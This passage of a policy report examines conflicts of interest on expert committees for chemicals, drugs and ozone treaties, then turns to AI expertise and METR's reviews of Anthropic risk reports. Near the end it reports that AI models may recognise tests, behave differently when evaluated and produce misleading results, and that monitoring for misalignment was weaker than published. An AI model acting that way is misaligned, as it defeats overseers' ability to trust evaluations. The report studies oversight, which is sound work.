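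The OPCW Board learns about industry partly through workshops, such as one it held with industry in 2017 on trends in chemical production. The OPCW dates the workshop's report 19 October, one day before the report of the Board's own session that month. Workshops are a sensible way for the Board to learn how factories are changing, because inspectors need to know what normal production looks like, but they also let companies describe what is normal. Companies would have an interest in persuading the Board that a new process needs no extra inspections, although the Director-General and the member states would still have to accept the Board's advice.

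Governments hold the important secrets about the weapons themselves. In May 2018, two months after the Salisbury attack, the OPCW's Director-General asked member states, not companies, for information on new types of nerve agents. A state that had worked on such agents, or on defences against them, could decide how much to reveal. The OPCW therefore depended on interested parties for evidence, as the POPRC did with the inhalers, and a form about members' shareholdings would not have addressed that dependence in either case.

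### Money for the organisations around a committee

A company can also fund professional societies, patient groups and researchers whose advice an international body will later seek. The best-known allegation of this kind concerns WHO's guidance on opioid painkillers. The guidance documents were not ECDD decisions and did not place any drug under international control or remove any from it.

In May 2019 two members of the US Congress, Katherine Clark and Hal Rogers, released a report alleging that Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, had influenced two WHO documents through organisations and specialists to which it had financial ties. WHO had published the first, on national policies for controlled medicines, in 2011 and the second, on treating persistent pain in children, in 2012. Purdue strongly denied the allegations, calling them baseless. WHO withdrew both documents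 in June 2019. It cited new scientific evidence and said the withdrawal would also address concerns about experts' conflicts of interest.

The withdrawal does not by itself prove that Purdue's money changed the text. Many patients in poorer countries die without morphine, and a specialist with no company ties could well have wanted WHO to encourage wider use. That makes this kind of funding hard to assess. A company can find people who already hold a helpful view and pay for their conferences, travel and publications, without having to change anyone's mind. Their opinions are sincere, but WHO hears them more often than it otherwise would.

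The case matters for the ECDD because the committee must consider therapeutic value, and its members would naturally treat WHO's treatment guidelines as a reliable source. If a company had influenced those guidelines, it could affect a scheduling review through experts it had never dealt with.

### Why declarations miss this, and what would help

The forms cover an individual's ties to a particular interest. Ganesan, Hanson and Basu were not members, so the POPRC had no reason to ask them for a declaration. The drug manufacturers who supplied the inhaler figures were openly representing their industry, so the Committee would have learned nothing new from one. A form is most likely to reveal influence through funding. WHO's form would reveal a grant from Purdue to an expert, and perhaps one from a patient group with an interest in the subject. But WHO would not learn from the form that the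 patient group got its money from Purdue, and the expert might not know either.

Publishing submissions would help with evidence from companies. The Committee already does some of this. For the 2025 meeting, the Stockholm Convention published a compilation of the comments on the draft risk profile for brominated dioxins and the responses to them. Such a document shows who asked for a change and whether the drafters accepted it, but it doesn't cover what people say in contact groups, at side events or in informal conversations.

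Requiring everyone to share evidence in advance also helps. Late in the same meeting, the Indian member, Amit Raj, cited several studies that were not in the draft and that the contact group had not discussed. Dawson ruled that members could not discuss the studies in plenary because they had not had a chance to review them. If applied consistently, the same rule would stop a company from introducing a favourable study on the last afternoon of a meeting.

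The secretariat could easily add a question about funding to the application that new observer organisations already fill in, though it would also need to ask existing observers and repeat the question every few years. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary of the 21st Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2025) offers a simple model. It states on its first page that the treaty secretariat paid specifically for the coverage and that the writers alone are responsible for the content. A similar line beside each observer's name would have linked the International Stewardship Centre to Velsicol without a search of trademark records. The rule should apply to campaign groups too, since their donors can also have views on what the treaty should ban. Requiring disclosure only above a threshold would spare small groups from listing every supporter.

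For national delegations, publishing each member's employer would be enough. UNEP did this for Basu in 2007, but a list of participants is of limited use to someone deciding, during a debate, how far to trust a speaker. The chair could ask speakers to name their employer the first time they speak.

None of these measures would give a committee evidence companies had never shared. For that it needs data from laboratories independent of those companies. The Stockholm Convention has a global monitoring programme, but it collects data only on chemicals already listed, so it can do little to help review new ones. The work is also slow. Tom Harner, one of the programme's coordinators, said that analysing the baseline for chlorinated paraffins alone had taken a year. Campaign groups also do some testing, and IPEN told the Committee that young children may already be taking in more brominated dioxins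 than the tolerable weekly amount. These results are independent of industry, but members have to bear in mind that IPEN wants the chemicals controlled.

Much research depends on someone having a product to sell. Brominated dioxins are unwanted by-products, so companies have had little reason to study them, and public laboratories have not filled the gap. The Committee had fewer potentially biased industry studies to assess than usual, but it also had less evidence overall, which made the review easier to delay.

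## Whether industry scientists should sit on such committees

Companies defended endosulfan at the POPRC as outsiders, through observers, government delegates and the data they supplied. Giving their scientists seats would also put those scientists in the small groups where members settle the final wording. Whether that is wise depends partly on how much a financial tie changes an expert's advice. The best measurements come from medicine, where researchers have compared the votes of expert committees with their members' declared financial ties.

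### What researchers have measured

In *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020) pooled 21 studies that compared advice from people with and without conflicts of interest. The studies covered treatment guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces such as editorials, and literature reviews. For each type of document, they asked whether a financial conflict made a recommendation in favour of a drug or device more likely.

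The result is a relative risk. A value of 1 means conflicts made no difference, and 1.20 means favourable recommendations were 20% more common where somebody had a conflict.

| What Nejstgaard and colleagues compared | Number in the analysis | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Individual committee members' votes | 17,816 | 1.14 | 1.07 to 1.21 |
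| Treatment guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Literature reviews | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| All four types of document | – | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

The first row compares meetings where at least one member had a financial tie with meetings where nobody did. The difference is roughly that between 78 and 65 favourable outcomes per 100 meetings. The interval just includes 1, so chance alone could explain the difference. The result for individual votes is smaller but much more precise.

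Another problem, besides chance, is that 15 of the 21 studies compared documents that differed in other ways, such as which cancer drugs they covered. A drug that works well may attract more trials, so that more of the leading specialists have worked for its maker, and committees may also recommend it more often. Industry ties and favourable recommendations would then occur together even if the ties had influenced nobody's judgement.

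Another weakness probably makes the effect look too small. Eleven of the studies relied entirely on the ties that experts disclosed, so they counted an expert with a hidden consultancy as independent. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a 2019 review in which 32% of medical guideline authors had undisclosed financial conflicts.

Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) examined how votes varied with the kind of financial tie a member had. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks these committees of outside experts to vote on questions about new drugs. The study covered 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only ties were to the sponsor, the company seeking approval, were more likely to vote in its favor than members with no ties (odds ratio 1.49).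 At that ratio, if 65% of members without ties voted for a drug, about 73% of members tied only to its maker would do so.

Members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone had an odds ratio of 4.97 for voting in favor of the drug, so on the same assumption about 90% of them would vote for it. An advisory board member helps a company plan and may come to share its hopes for a product. A single speaking fee is less likely to have that effect.

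Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors voted much like members with no ties. Their odds ratio for favouring the sponsor, compared with untied members, was 1.16, a difference that chance could easily produce. Those who had taken honoraria from both sides were less likely than untied members to favour the sponsor, according to the Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016), a press release on the study. Perhaps an expert whom several rivals pay has little reason to please any one of them. But the gap between 1.16 and the 1.49 for members tied only to the sponsor could also be due to chance, so it would be rash to write a rule that treats multiple ties as harmless.

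Earlier and smaller studies of FDA votes had found no statistically significant link. In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, Cooper and Golec (2019) found a consistent but weak link between conflicts and votes for approval when they used the FDA's narrow definition. Under a broader definition, members with ties were significantly less likely to vote for approval. Members' level of expertise explained their votes better than their financial ties did.

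Cooper and Golec also examined what happened after Congress passed a law that in effect kept conflicted experts off the committees. The average expertise of members fell sharply, and votes for approval went up, though Congress had presumably expected them to go down. One possible explanation is that the excluded specialists knew the drugs' weaknesses best. Critics inside and outside the FDA had already warned that strict rules could make its decisions worse, as the Searle Civil Justice Institute reported in 2013.

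The FDA's rules largely overlook the patient and consumer representatives on its drug committees, who rarely take money from companies themselves. In the newest study, *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) checked the organisations these representatives helped to run or were active in. At 38% of the 234 meetings held from 2013 to 2022 that they studied, at least one representative was active in a group that drug companies were funding that year. At 11%, the funders included the sponsor of the drug under review.

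They did not measure whether this affected anybody's vote. They found that representatives often failed to mention these groups at meetings, and that the relevant section of the FDA's disclosure form, titled "Other Involvements", takes up about 2% of the form. Excluding company employees from a committee would not stop money from arriving this way.

### How far the results apply to treaties

Of the three committees, the ECDD is most like those in the studies because it also assesses drugs. The findings give some support to WHO's practice of asking about the kind and size of a tie. They are less applicable to chemicals. Nejstgaard and colleagues excluded studies of other industries because the effect might differ there. They do mention a review of nutrition research that found a relative risk of 1.31, with an interval that again just included 1.

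Pham-Kanter's reassuring result about multiple ties may not apply to a treaty listing. A drug company may gain when a product competing for the same patients fails, but all manufacturers of chlorpyrifos lose if the treaty bans it. An expert who advises two of them therefore has more reason to oppose the ban than an expert who advises only one. Only a tie to a company that sells a substitute would give the expert a reason to support the ban.

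A modest bias could also do more damage in a treaty committee than in an FDA committee. The FDA makes its own decision after its committee votes, but a few hesitant members of the POPRC can delay a chemical's progress.

The studies provide little evidence on how government interests affect experts, a question that matters a great deal for treaties. None of the 21 studies examined officials whose ministries had a stake in the outcome, and the review excluded conflicts of interest that belong to an institution rather than a person.

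The voting studies did not test what happens when a committee gives seats to company employees. The experts they covered were mostly academics and doctors with a consultancy, a grant or some shares. The FDA does put an industry representative on its drug committees, but without a vote. An employee's whole salary depends on the company, so it seems reasonable to expect employment to have a stronger effect than a consultancy.

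A difference in votes also doesn't show who was right. A researcher can count how often members with conflicts of interest side with a company, but would need to know how the drug later performed to tell whether those members were too lenient or their colleagues too strict. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016), a conference paper on the FDA committees, addressed part of this problem by estimating each member's skill separately from their bias, because the two may be correlated.

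### The case for keeping company scientists out

The recent argument over exclusion began while governments were designing a new UN panel to assess the science on chemicals, waste and pollution. Schäffer, Groh and colleagues (2023), in *Conflicts of Interest in the Assessment of Chemicals, Waste, and Pollution*, urged governments to protect the panel from conflicts of interest. Most of the 32 authors work at universities or public research institutes, and a few work for campaigning or legal organisations, including Greenpeace. The group also wrote a policy brief for delegates to the December 2023 negotiating session, Stockholm University's *Conflicts of Interest in the Assessment of Chemicals, Waste and Pollution* (2023).

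Their main concern is the deliberate manufacture of doubt. An industry can protect its product by attacking the evidence against it, or by promoting a misleading account of its own, without having to prove the product safe. A company scientist with a seat on the POPRC would only have to persuade others that the file on a chemical is incomplete, as most files are, rather than that the chemical is harmless.

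The usual precedent for excluding industry scientists is WHO's tobacco treaty, which requires governments to protect their health policies from the industry's commercial interests. The comparison is useful but imperfect. No government needs a tobacco company's help to find a substitute for cigarettes, whereas hospitals need inhalers, and the people who know whether a manufacturer can make them without PFOB work for the manufacturers.

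Schäffer and colleagues reject the claim that industry must take part directly because it holds essential data. The POPRC's practice supports their view. The drug manufacturers gave the Committee their figures on PFOI as observers, and a vote would not have made those figures more complete. A seat might even have weakened scrutiny if members had been reluctant to question a colleague as hard as they questioned an observer.

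They also propose an independent auditor to check that the panel's participants are chosen according to the conflict rules, and to read its assessments for biased use of evidence. The first task is fairly ordinary and would have helped at the POPRC, where a government vets its own candidate. The second is much harder, because anyone able to judge whether a toxicology report treats the evidence fairly would need the same training as its authors, and could have their own view about the chemical.

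### The objection that everyone has interests

Opponents of exclusion often argue that no expert is neutral. Academics want grants and recognition, campaign groups need causes that attract donors, and officials need to please ministers. On this view, excluding only company scientists removes one set of interests and leaves the others.

Medical research offers a little support. In a study of 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening, panels that included a radiologist were about twice as likely to recommend routine screening. With so few guidelines, the true figure could be anywhere from slightly less likely to almost five times as likely. Radiologists believe in screening and also earn money from it, so even this study does not show whether belief or income explains any difference.

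The usual answer is to distinguish a conflict of interest from a point of view. Under the conflict of interest policy of the IPCC (2024), the UN's scientific panel on climate change, experts are biased but not conflicted if they hold a strong opinion that they believe to be correct and gain nothing personally from it. The remedy for bias is to choose people with different opinions. Schäffer's group likewise asked the designers of the chemicals panel not to confuse financial or political conflicts with legitimate interests and biases. Nejstgaard and colleagues are wary of treating personal beliefs as conflicts, because every researcher has them.

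This answer is convincing for most cases. A toxicologist who has warned about pesticides for twenty years can change their mind and keep their job, at least if they have tenure, but a company scientist who votes to ban the company's best-selling product may lose theirs. The company can also give its scientist instructions, whereas a scientist with only a reputation to protect has nobody instructing them. And a committee can balance a sceptic with an enthusiast, but to balance a manufacturer's employee it would need someone with an equal financial stake in the opposite result, who may not exist.

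The line is less clear for people whose income depends on a problem being serious. A laboratory that depends on grants to study a pollutant would lose funding if everyone concluded that the pollutant was harmless, and a campaign group might too. These interests are usually smaller and less direct than a manufacturer's, but they are material, and a conflict policy that covers only ties to companies would miss them. The objection is therefore a good reason to ask everyone the same questions about their interests, rather than to stop asking.

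### What a seat could add

Advocates of including industry scientists point out that regulators often misjudge what is technically possible. An engineer who runs a production line knows which steps are hard to change, how long customers take to approve a new part and which substitute failed last year. Little of this appears in journals. A university chemist can establish that an alternative exists but may not know whether anyone could make enough of it by 2030.

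Members also have more time with the evidence than observers do. They follow a chemical through several meetings and read the drafts closely, so a company scientist on the committee could point out early that an overlooked sector depends on it. Such warnings might have spared the POPRC some of the unexpected requests for exemptions in 2025. But one seat would not have solved the problem, because an engineer from a car manufacturer, for example, would not have known much more about semiconductors than the toxicologists did.

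The second argument is that companies, which have to carry out most treaty obligations, may accept a deadline more readily if engineers they trust have judged it achievable. They are more likely to lobby for exemptions from a ban they consider impossible to meet. Engineers on the committee also take its findings back to their employers, who can start redesigning products before the law requires it.

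Climate science offers a precedent for mixed authorship, since employees of fossil fuel companies have helped write major IPCC reports. However, the IPCC assesses evidence and does not recommend controls on particular products, so its authors rarely influence whether something their employer sells is restricted. Recommending such controls is most of a listing committee's work.

Including industry scientists could also be unfair to other companies. A member from one manufacturer would see competitors' confidential submissions, or at least hear about them in closed groups, and could influence which substitute the committee regards as practical. SC-1/8 forbids POPRC members to profit from inside information, but an employee who learns what a rival's new process costs cannot easily forget it. A company without a seat might reasonably submit less information in response.

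### Company engineers on the ozone committees

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that damage the ozone layer, has included industry experts on its committees for more than three decades. Its Technology and Economic Assessment Panel has committees on particular uses of the chemicals, such as refrigeration, foams, fire protection and fumigation. Experts from companies that make or use the substances are full members, alongside officials, academics and consultants. They serve in a personal capacity, and the secretariat publishes their declarations of interest on its website, unlike the POPRC's secretariat.

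These committees advise on how quickly users can give up a substance and whether a request for an exemption is justified. A separate scientific panel, which relies mainly on atmospheric researchers, assesses whether the substance harms the ozone layer. A manufacturer's engineer can therefore use a committee seat to argue that farmers or hospitals need more time, but not to argue that the chemical is safe.

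The early results were impressive. The original treaty required industrialised countries only to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known ozone-depleting chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. After the first technical assessments suggested that much faster cuts were possible, governments agreed in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000. In 1992 they moved the deadline for industrialised countries forward to 1996, and set a 1994 deadline for halons, used to put out fires in aircraft and around electrical equipment.

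Industry members from electronics companies, for example, were helpful. Their companies had used a CFC to clean circuit boards, and their engineers found that they could clean the boards with water instead, or change the soldering so that no cleaning was needed. Because these companies bought CFCs rather than sold them, they lost little by giving them up, and they could tell governments from experience that the change worked.

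The world has since phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. The technical committees deserve only part of the credit. The discovery of the ozone hole had alarmed governments, rich countries paid for much of the conversion in poorer ones, and some of the largest CFC producers had substitutes to sell.

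Many of the substitutes were hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments had to amend the treaty to phase them down too. A committee with many members from the fluorochemical industry might well have been slower to favour older refrigerants such as ammonia, although governments and equipment makers had their own reasons for preferring the new chemicals, including ammonia's toxicity.

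Methyl bromide, a gas farmers used to sterilise soil before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes, was a much harder case. Industrialised countries were to stop using it by 2005, but the treaty allowed exemptions for "critical" uses without a feasible alternative. A technical committee assessed each request. Some of its members had ties to companies that sold or applied the gas, and others had worked on replacing it.

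For 2005 the United States asked for an exemption equal to 39% of the amount it had used in 1991. Governments could not agree on this and other requests in November 2003, so they held an extraordinary meeting in Montreal the following March, where they allowed the United States 35%. Critics found it hard to reconcile such a large figure with the committee's earlier finding that alternatives existed for most uses. Growers answered that a fumigant that worked in a trial might fail in their soil or be illegal in their state.

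The dispute was partly about the committee itself. Campaigners distrusted members with ties to the fumigant business, while governments that wanted exemptions complained that the committee did not adequately explain its decisions. In late 2004 the Parties revised its working procedures to put more emphasis on disclosure and giving reasons. The American exemptions then shrank every year and ended after 2016, so the phase-out was completed about a decade late.

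The difference from the circuit-board case probably has more to do with who stood to lose than with anyone's integrity. Electronics companies could replace CFCs and keep selling the same products. Methyl bromide's producers would lose the product itself, and growers feared losing part of their crop. When most of the industry members on a committee have the same stake, they cannot check each other's claims the way a chemical's user can check its seller's.

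The ozone committees are a model for the POPRC mainly in the last stage of a review, which covers alternatives and costs. Their example is a much weaker argument for seating a manufacturer's scientist in the earlier stages, when the Committee judges how dangerous a chemical is.

### The cancer agency's invited specialists

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), WHO's cancer agency, hears from experts with conflicts of interest but does not let them decide its classifications. It convenes a working group to judge whether something, such as a chemical or a type of work, can cause cancer. The members study the published evidence and place the suspected cause in one of several categories, from "carcinogenic to humans" to "not classifiable". IARC does not ban anything, but regulators and courts pay close attention to its conclusions.

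A scientist with important knowledge and a real or apparent conflict of interest can attend an IARC meeting as an "invited specialist". Invited specialists may speak in the discussions and write background text, for example on how companies make and use a chemical. They may not chair the meeting or a subgroup, draft any text that describes or interprets the cancer data, or take part in the final evaluation. Companies can also send observers. WHO's general rules allow something similar to the invited specialist role, but IARC has made it a standing category that everyone understands before the meeting begins.

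Invited specialists can also have ties to campaign groups. When IARC evaluated the weedkiller glyphosate in 2015, one invited specialist was Christopher Portier, a retired US government scientist who worked part-time for the Environmental Defense Fund, an environmental campaign group. Monsanto, which made the best-known glyphosate product, had an observer at the meeting. Under IARC's rules, neither Portier nor the observer could vote.

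Critics still attacked the working group's classification of glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans", citing Portier's presence among other complaints. Even without a vote, an invited specialist can influence people by speaking. Kanter and Mankowitz note that the FDA believes committee members have their main impact by contributing to the discussion. If so, taking away the vote removes the smaller part of a member's influence. The arrangement at least lets the other members know whose remarks to treat with care.

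IARC can also manage without company scientists more easily than most committees because it relies on studies that are openly available. Later in 2015 the European Food Safety Authority, which also had the manufacturers' unpublished studies, concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people. The two bodies differed in other ways too, including how they treated commercial mixtures containing glyphosate. But the episode illustrates that a committee may miss something important if it ignores unpublished company data, and that it has to trust studies outsiders cannot check if it uses them.

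The system needs enough experts without conflicts of interest to form a working group. Universities and public agencies can supply these experts for a widely used pesticide. But in a field where almost everyone with relevant knowledge has worked for the manufacturers, the invited specialists could outnumber the people allowed to decide.

### The UN chemicals panel's unfinished policy

Governments established the UN's new Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel on Chemicals, Waste and Pollution in June 2025, but they have not yet settled some of these questions for it. Its original mandate, from the UN Environment Assembly in 2022, required both a way of handling conflicts of interest and protection for commercially sensitive information, as the Geneva Environment Network's *Procedures for Addressing Conflicts of Interest* (2023) sets out. These aims can conflict, since a company may describe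 data as a trade secret when others need those data to check its claims.

The UN Environment Programme secretariat's *Proposal for a conflict-of-interest policy for the science-policy panel* (November 2023) was the first draft of the panel's conflict policy. Negotiators worked on parts of it, but when they founded the panel they forwarded the draft to its first plenary session instead of adopting it. By contrast, the Stockholm Convention's Parties adopted the POPRC's conflict rules at their first Conference.

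A paper that campaigners published before the plenary gives an idea of what remained open. According to IPEN's *Quick Views on the First Plenary of the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel* (2026), governments had yet to agree on these points:

- whether experts must declare interests from the past four years or only current ones
- whether they must declare every real, potential or apparent conflict, or only those that are "significant and relevant"
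- which of the people and partner organisations involved in the panel's work the policy covers.

If experts need to declare only significant interests, each of them decides what is significant, and nobody else can review that decision. At WHO, staff decide what is significant after seeing the expert's declaration form. IPEN wanted the panel's conflict-of-interest committee to decide, and wanted the declarations and the results of any investigation to be public.

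IPEN also objected to a draft procedure for protecting commercially sensitive information, pointing out that neither the IPCC nor the equivalent panel on biodiversity has one. At most, it would keep a statement that information on health and environmental safety is never confidential, as in the Stockholm Convention. The draft financial rules would stop private contributions from exceeding public ones in any two-year period. Private donors could still provide half of the panel's voluntary funds, although its founding document requires contributions to come without conditions and bars them from steering its work.

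At its meeting in Geneva from 2 to 6 February 2026, the plenary elected a chair, Osvaldo Álvarez Pérez of Chile, and most of the other officers, but could not agree on its rules of procedure and never adopted an agenda. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 February 2026* (2026) records no negotiation of the conflict-of-interest policy. The EU and its member states, which supported the policy, had hoped to work on it "if time would allow", according to the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the first session of the Plenary* (2026). That document attributes the lack of progress to a small group of countries that refused to discuss anything else until the rules were complete.

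Governments also did not get as far as negotiating who will sit on the Interdisciplinary Expert Committee, which is to do the panel's scientific work. In *A new intergovernmental science-policy panel on chemicals, waste and pollution (ISP-CWP)*, Alexander-White and Welton suggest a structure that would include scientists from civil society. Some delegations wanted to keep the option of private meetings for the panel's subsidiary bodies, which could include the expert committee. If they succeed, published declarations of interest will matter more, because outsiders will have no other way to judge how members' interests affect their work.

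Delegates from 90 member countries and the EU met again in Bangkok from 1 to 3 October 2026, but only to discuss the rules of procedure informally. In November the panel still had no work programme, as the Geneva Environment Network's *Science for Delivering the Global Framework on Chemicals* (2026) noted. The network's *Briefing on the Outcome of the Informal Technical Meeting* (2026) lists an online briefing for 14 December on the Bangkok meeting and preparations for the resumed plenary, but gives no date for the plenary.

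When the plenary resumes, a conflict-of-interest policy will probably need every government's agreement. Governments have agreed that the panel will decide matters of substance by consensus and may vote only on procedure. One country could therefore hold up the policy because it wants its companies' scientists on the expert committee or wants to keep their declarations of interest private.

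## Where AI expertise sits and how existing AI panels handle it

The chemicals panel can look for toxicologists in universities and public agencies. An AI committee is usually expected to have a harder search, because so many of the people who understand the most capable systems work for frontier developers, the companies that build them. The available figures show that computing power and models are concentrated in these companies, but they are weaker evidence that expertise is too.

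### Who has the computers, the models and the researchers

The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that companies' share of AI supercomputing had risen from 40% in 2019 to 80%. Industry produced nearly 90% of the notable models released in 2024, up from about 60% in 2023, according to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025.

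According to the AI Index, new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went to industry and academia in roughly equal numbers in 2011, but by 2022 about 70% went to industry and 20% to academia. "Industry" here includes banks, carmakers and start-ups, so most of these people may never have worked on a frontier model. Many senior researchers also have two employers. Silvio Savarese, for example, is both chief scientist of the software company Salesforce and a professor at Stanford, so a count by employer could put him in either industry or academia.

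The shortage appears worse for most national governments. The UN panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable models. It also found that skill in evaluating models is concentrated where companies build them. A government that wanted to send its own expert to an AI committee, as governments do at the POPRC, might have nobody suitable to send.

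### Training methods, unreleased models and testing

An engineer at a frontier developer may know how the company trains its models, have used unreleased models, and be good at finding out what a model can do. Outsiders lack some of these advantages much more than they lack others.

Knowledge of training methods is probably the hardest to get from outside the companies. Researchers publish the general techniques, and some companies let anyone download finished models. But developers keep secret the details of a leading model's training data, computing budget and training tasks. Former employees know some of this, though their knowledge goes out of date quickly and they may have signed confidentiality agreements. They may still own shares in the company, which a declaration form should reveal.

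Companies decide who can access their unreleased models. In mid-July 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had an internal system called Model 2 that was slightly more capable overall than anything it had released. Even an expert professor with a paid account could not have tested it, and a treaty committee that examined only public models would have missed this more capable system.

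Outsiders can match AI developers' staff most easily in testing skill. Testers need to know how to set a model difficult tasks, get its best performance and tell whether the result means anything. They can learn this without working at a developer. The British government set up what is now the UK AI Security Institute in 2023 to do this work, and the institute has tested models before their release under voluntary agreements with companies. It also hired people from those companies, including Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and became its chief scientist.

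Staff at an institute of this kind are paid by the government, not by developers, but they need the companies' cooperation to see a model early. The institute also belongs to a ministry that wants AI companies to invest in Britain. As the endosulfan review showed, a government scientist can also have an employer with an interest in the outcome.

Even the best testers work with immature methods. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on tests of alignment, meaning how far a model behaves as its developers intend, but training may only have taught the model to do well on those tests. Unlike a pesticide, an AI system may also behave differently because it has recognised that it is being tested. The UN panel says leading systems are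 getting better at recognising tests and at producing misleading results.

### What METR could judge from Anthropic's evidence

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has had more chances than most outsiders to examine a developer's internal workings. Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues, with evidence, that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR has reviewed several of these reports, with access to varying amounts of private information.

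| METR's review | Subject | What METR had | Conclusion | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Automated research | The February report and further non-public material | Risk very low | Anthropic's evidence did not establish this |
| October 2026 | Misalignment | The internal version of the August report | Risk probably low | The evidence could not confidently rule out misalignment |
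| November 2026 | Automated research | A private version of the August report and extensive non-public data | Risk low | The models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |

The October review concerned misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal report, and the reviewers call their review relatively lightweight. They could judge how well Anthropic argued its case, but they could not check whether the report described the data fairly.

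That was still enough for some useful criticism. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do great harm, and much less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

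The private version also led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because it contained examples that the company had left out of the public version. A committee that read only the public version would have had too favourable an impression of the monitoring, even if every sentence in it was true.

The May review best shows what outsiders can contribute on their own. It covered the risk that a model could automate research and development, including research on AI itself. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its own staff used the model. METR (2026) objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's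 release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. An unreleased model has no such public record, so a committee reviewing one would have to rely more on the developer's case.

METR also got access by request in earlier reviews. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied internal documents and written answers and let METR interview staff. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied an unredacted report and answered more than two dozen questions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. An outside body can evidently gain the confidence of competing companies, at least when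 participation is voluntary.

### Better access and less to publish

In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave a METR team what it calls employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received workspace and equipment in the company's offices. Anthropic kept the right to require redaction of some sensitive findings.

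METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

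The lightweight October review, by contrast, appeared without redactions, although Anthropic could have vetoed it. The difference probably reflects how much the reviewers saw rather than growing secrecy, since reviewers who see little of commercial value write little that a company would want to remove. With better access, reviewers can reach a better-founded judgement, but other people may find it harder to check.

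Access did affect the substance of METR's conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the same private data, METR agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July had been low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. If a treaty imposed controls at a threshold, that disagreement could matter more than the agreement about present danger. Even with the data, researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain how to interpret it. More access cannot remove that kind of uncertainty, so a committee would still have to decide how much evidence was enough.

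Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company works this way. Some safety information could help malicious users, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The company therefore wants trusted evaluators to see this information and publish reasoned conclusions. It also says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

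Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, wants evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Outside scientists could then form their own views instead of relying on an evaluator's judgement, and could tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one. Rival companies could also learn each other's safety methods, which they find hard to share privately. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. Her aim is in tension with Anthropic's, because a detailed account of how a company monitors its models in training may also reveal something about the training to competitors.

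Some critics doubt that METR is independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic's staff to be a meaningful check, and that it is powerless if Anthropic withdraws its access. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. He argues that an accountant with comparable ties might have to give up the audit.

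METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic while the company held a veto counts in METR's favour. It does not fully answer the objection, because friendships can affect which questions people think to ask, and readers cannot know what METR would have written without them. In the terms used for treaty committees, these ties are at least an apparent conflict. They would be easy to miss on a form that asked only about jobs, grants and shares. They may also be common among the best-qualified candidates, because the field is so small.

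### How the UN chose its AI panel

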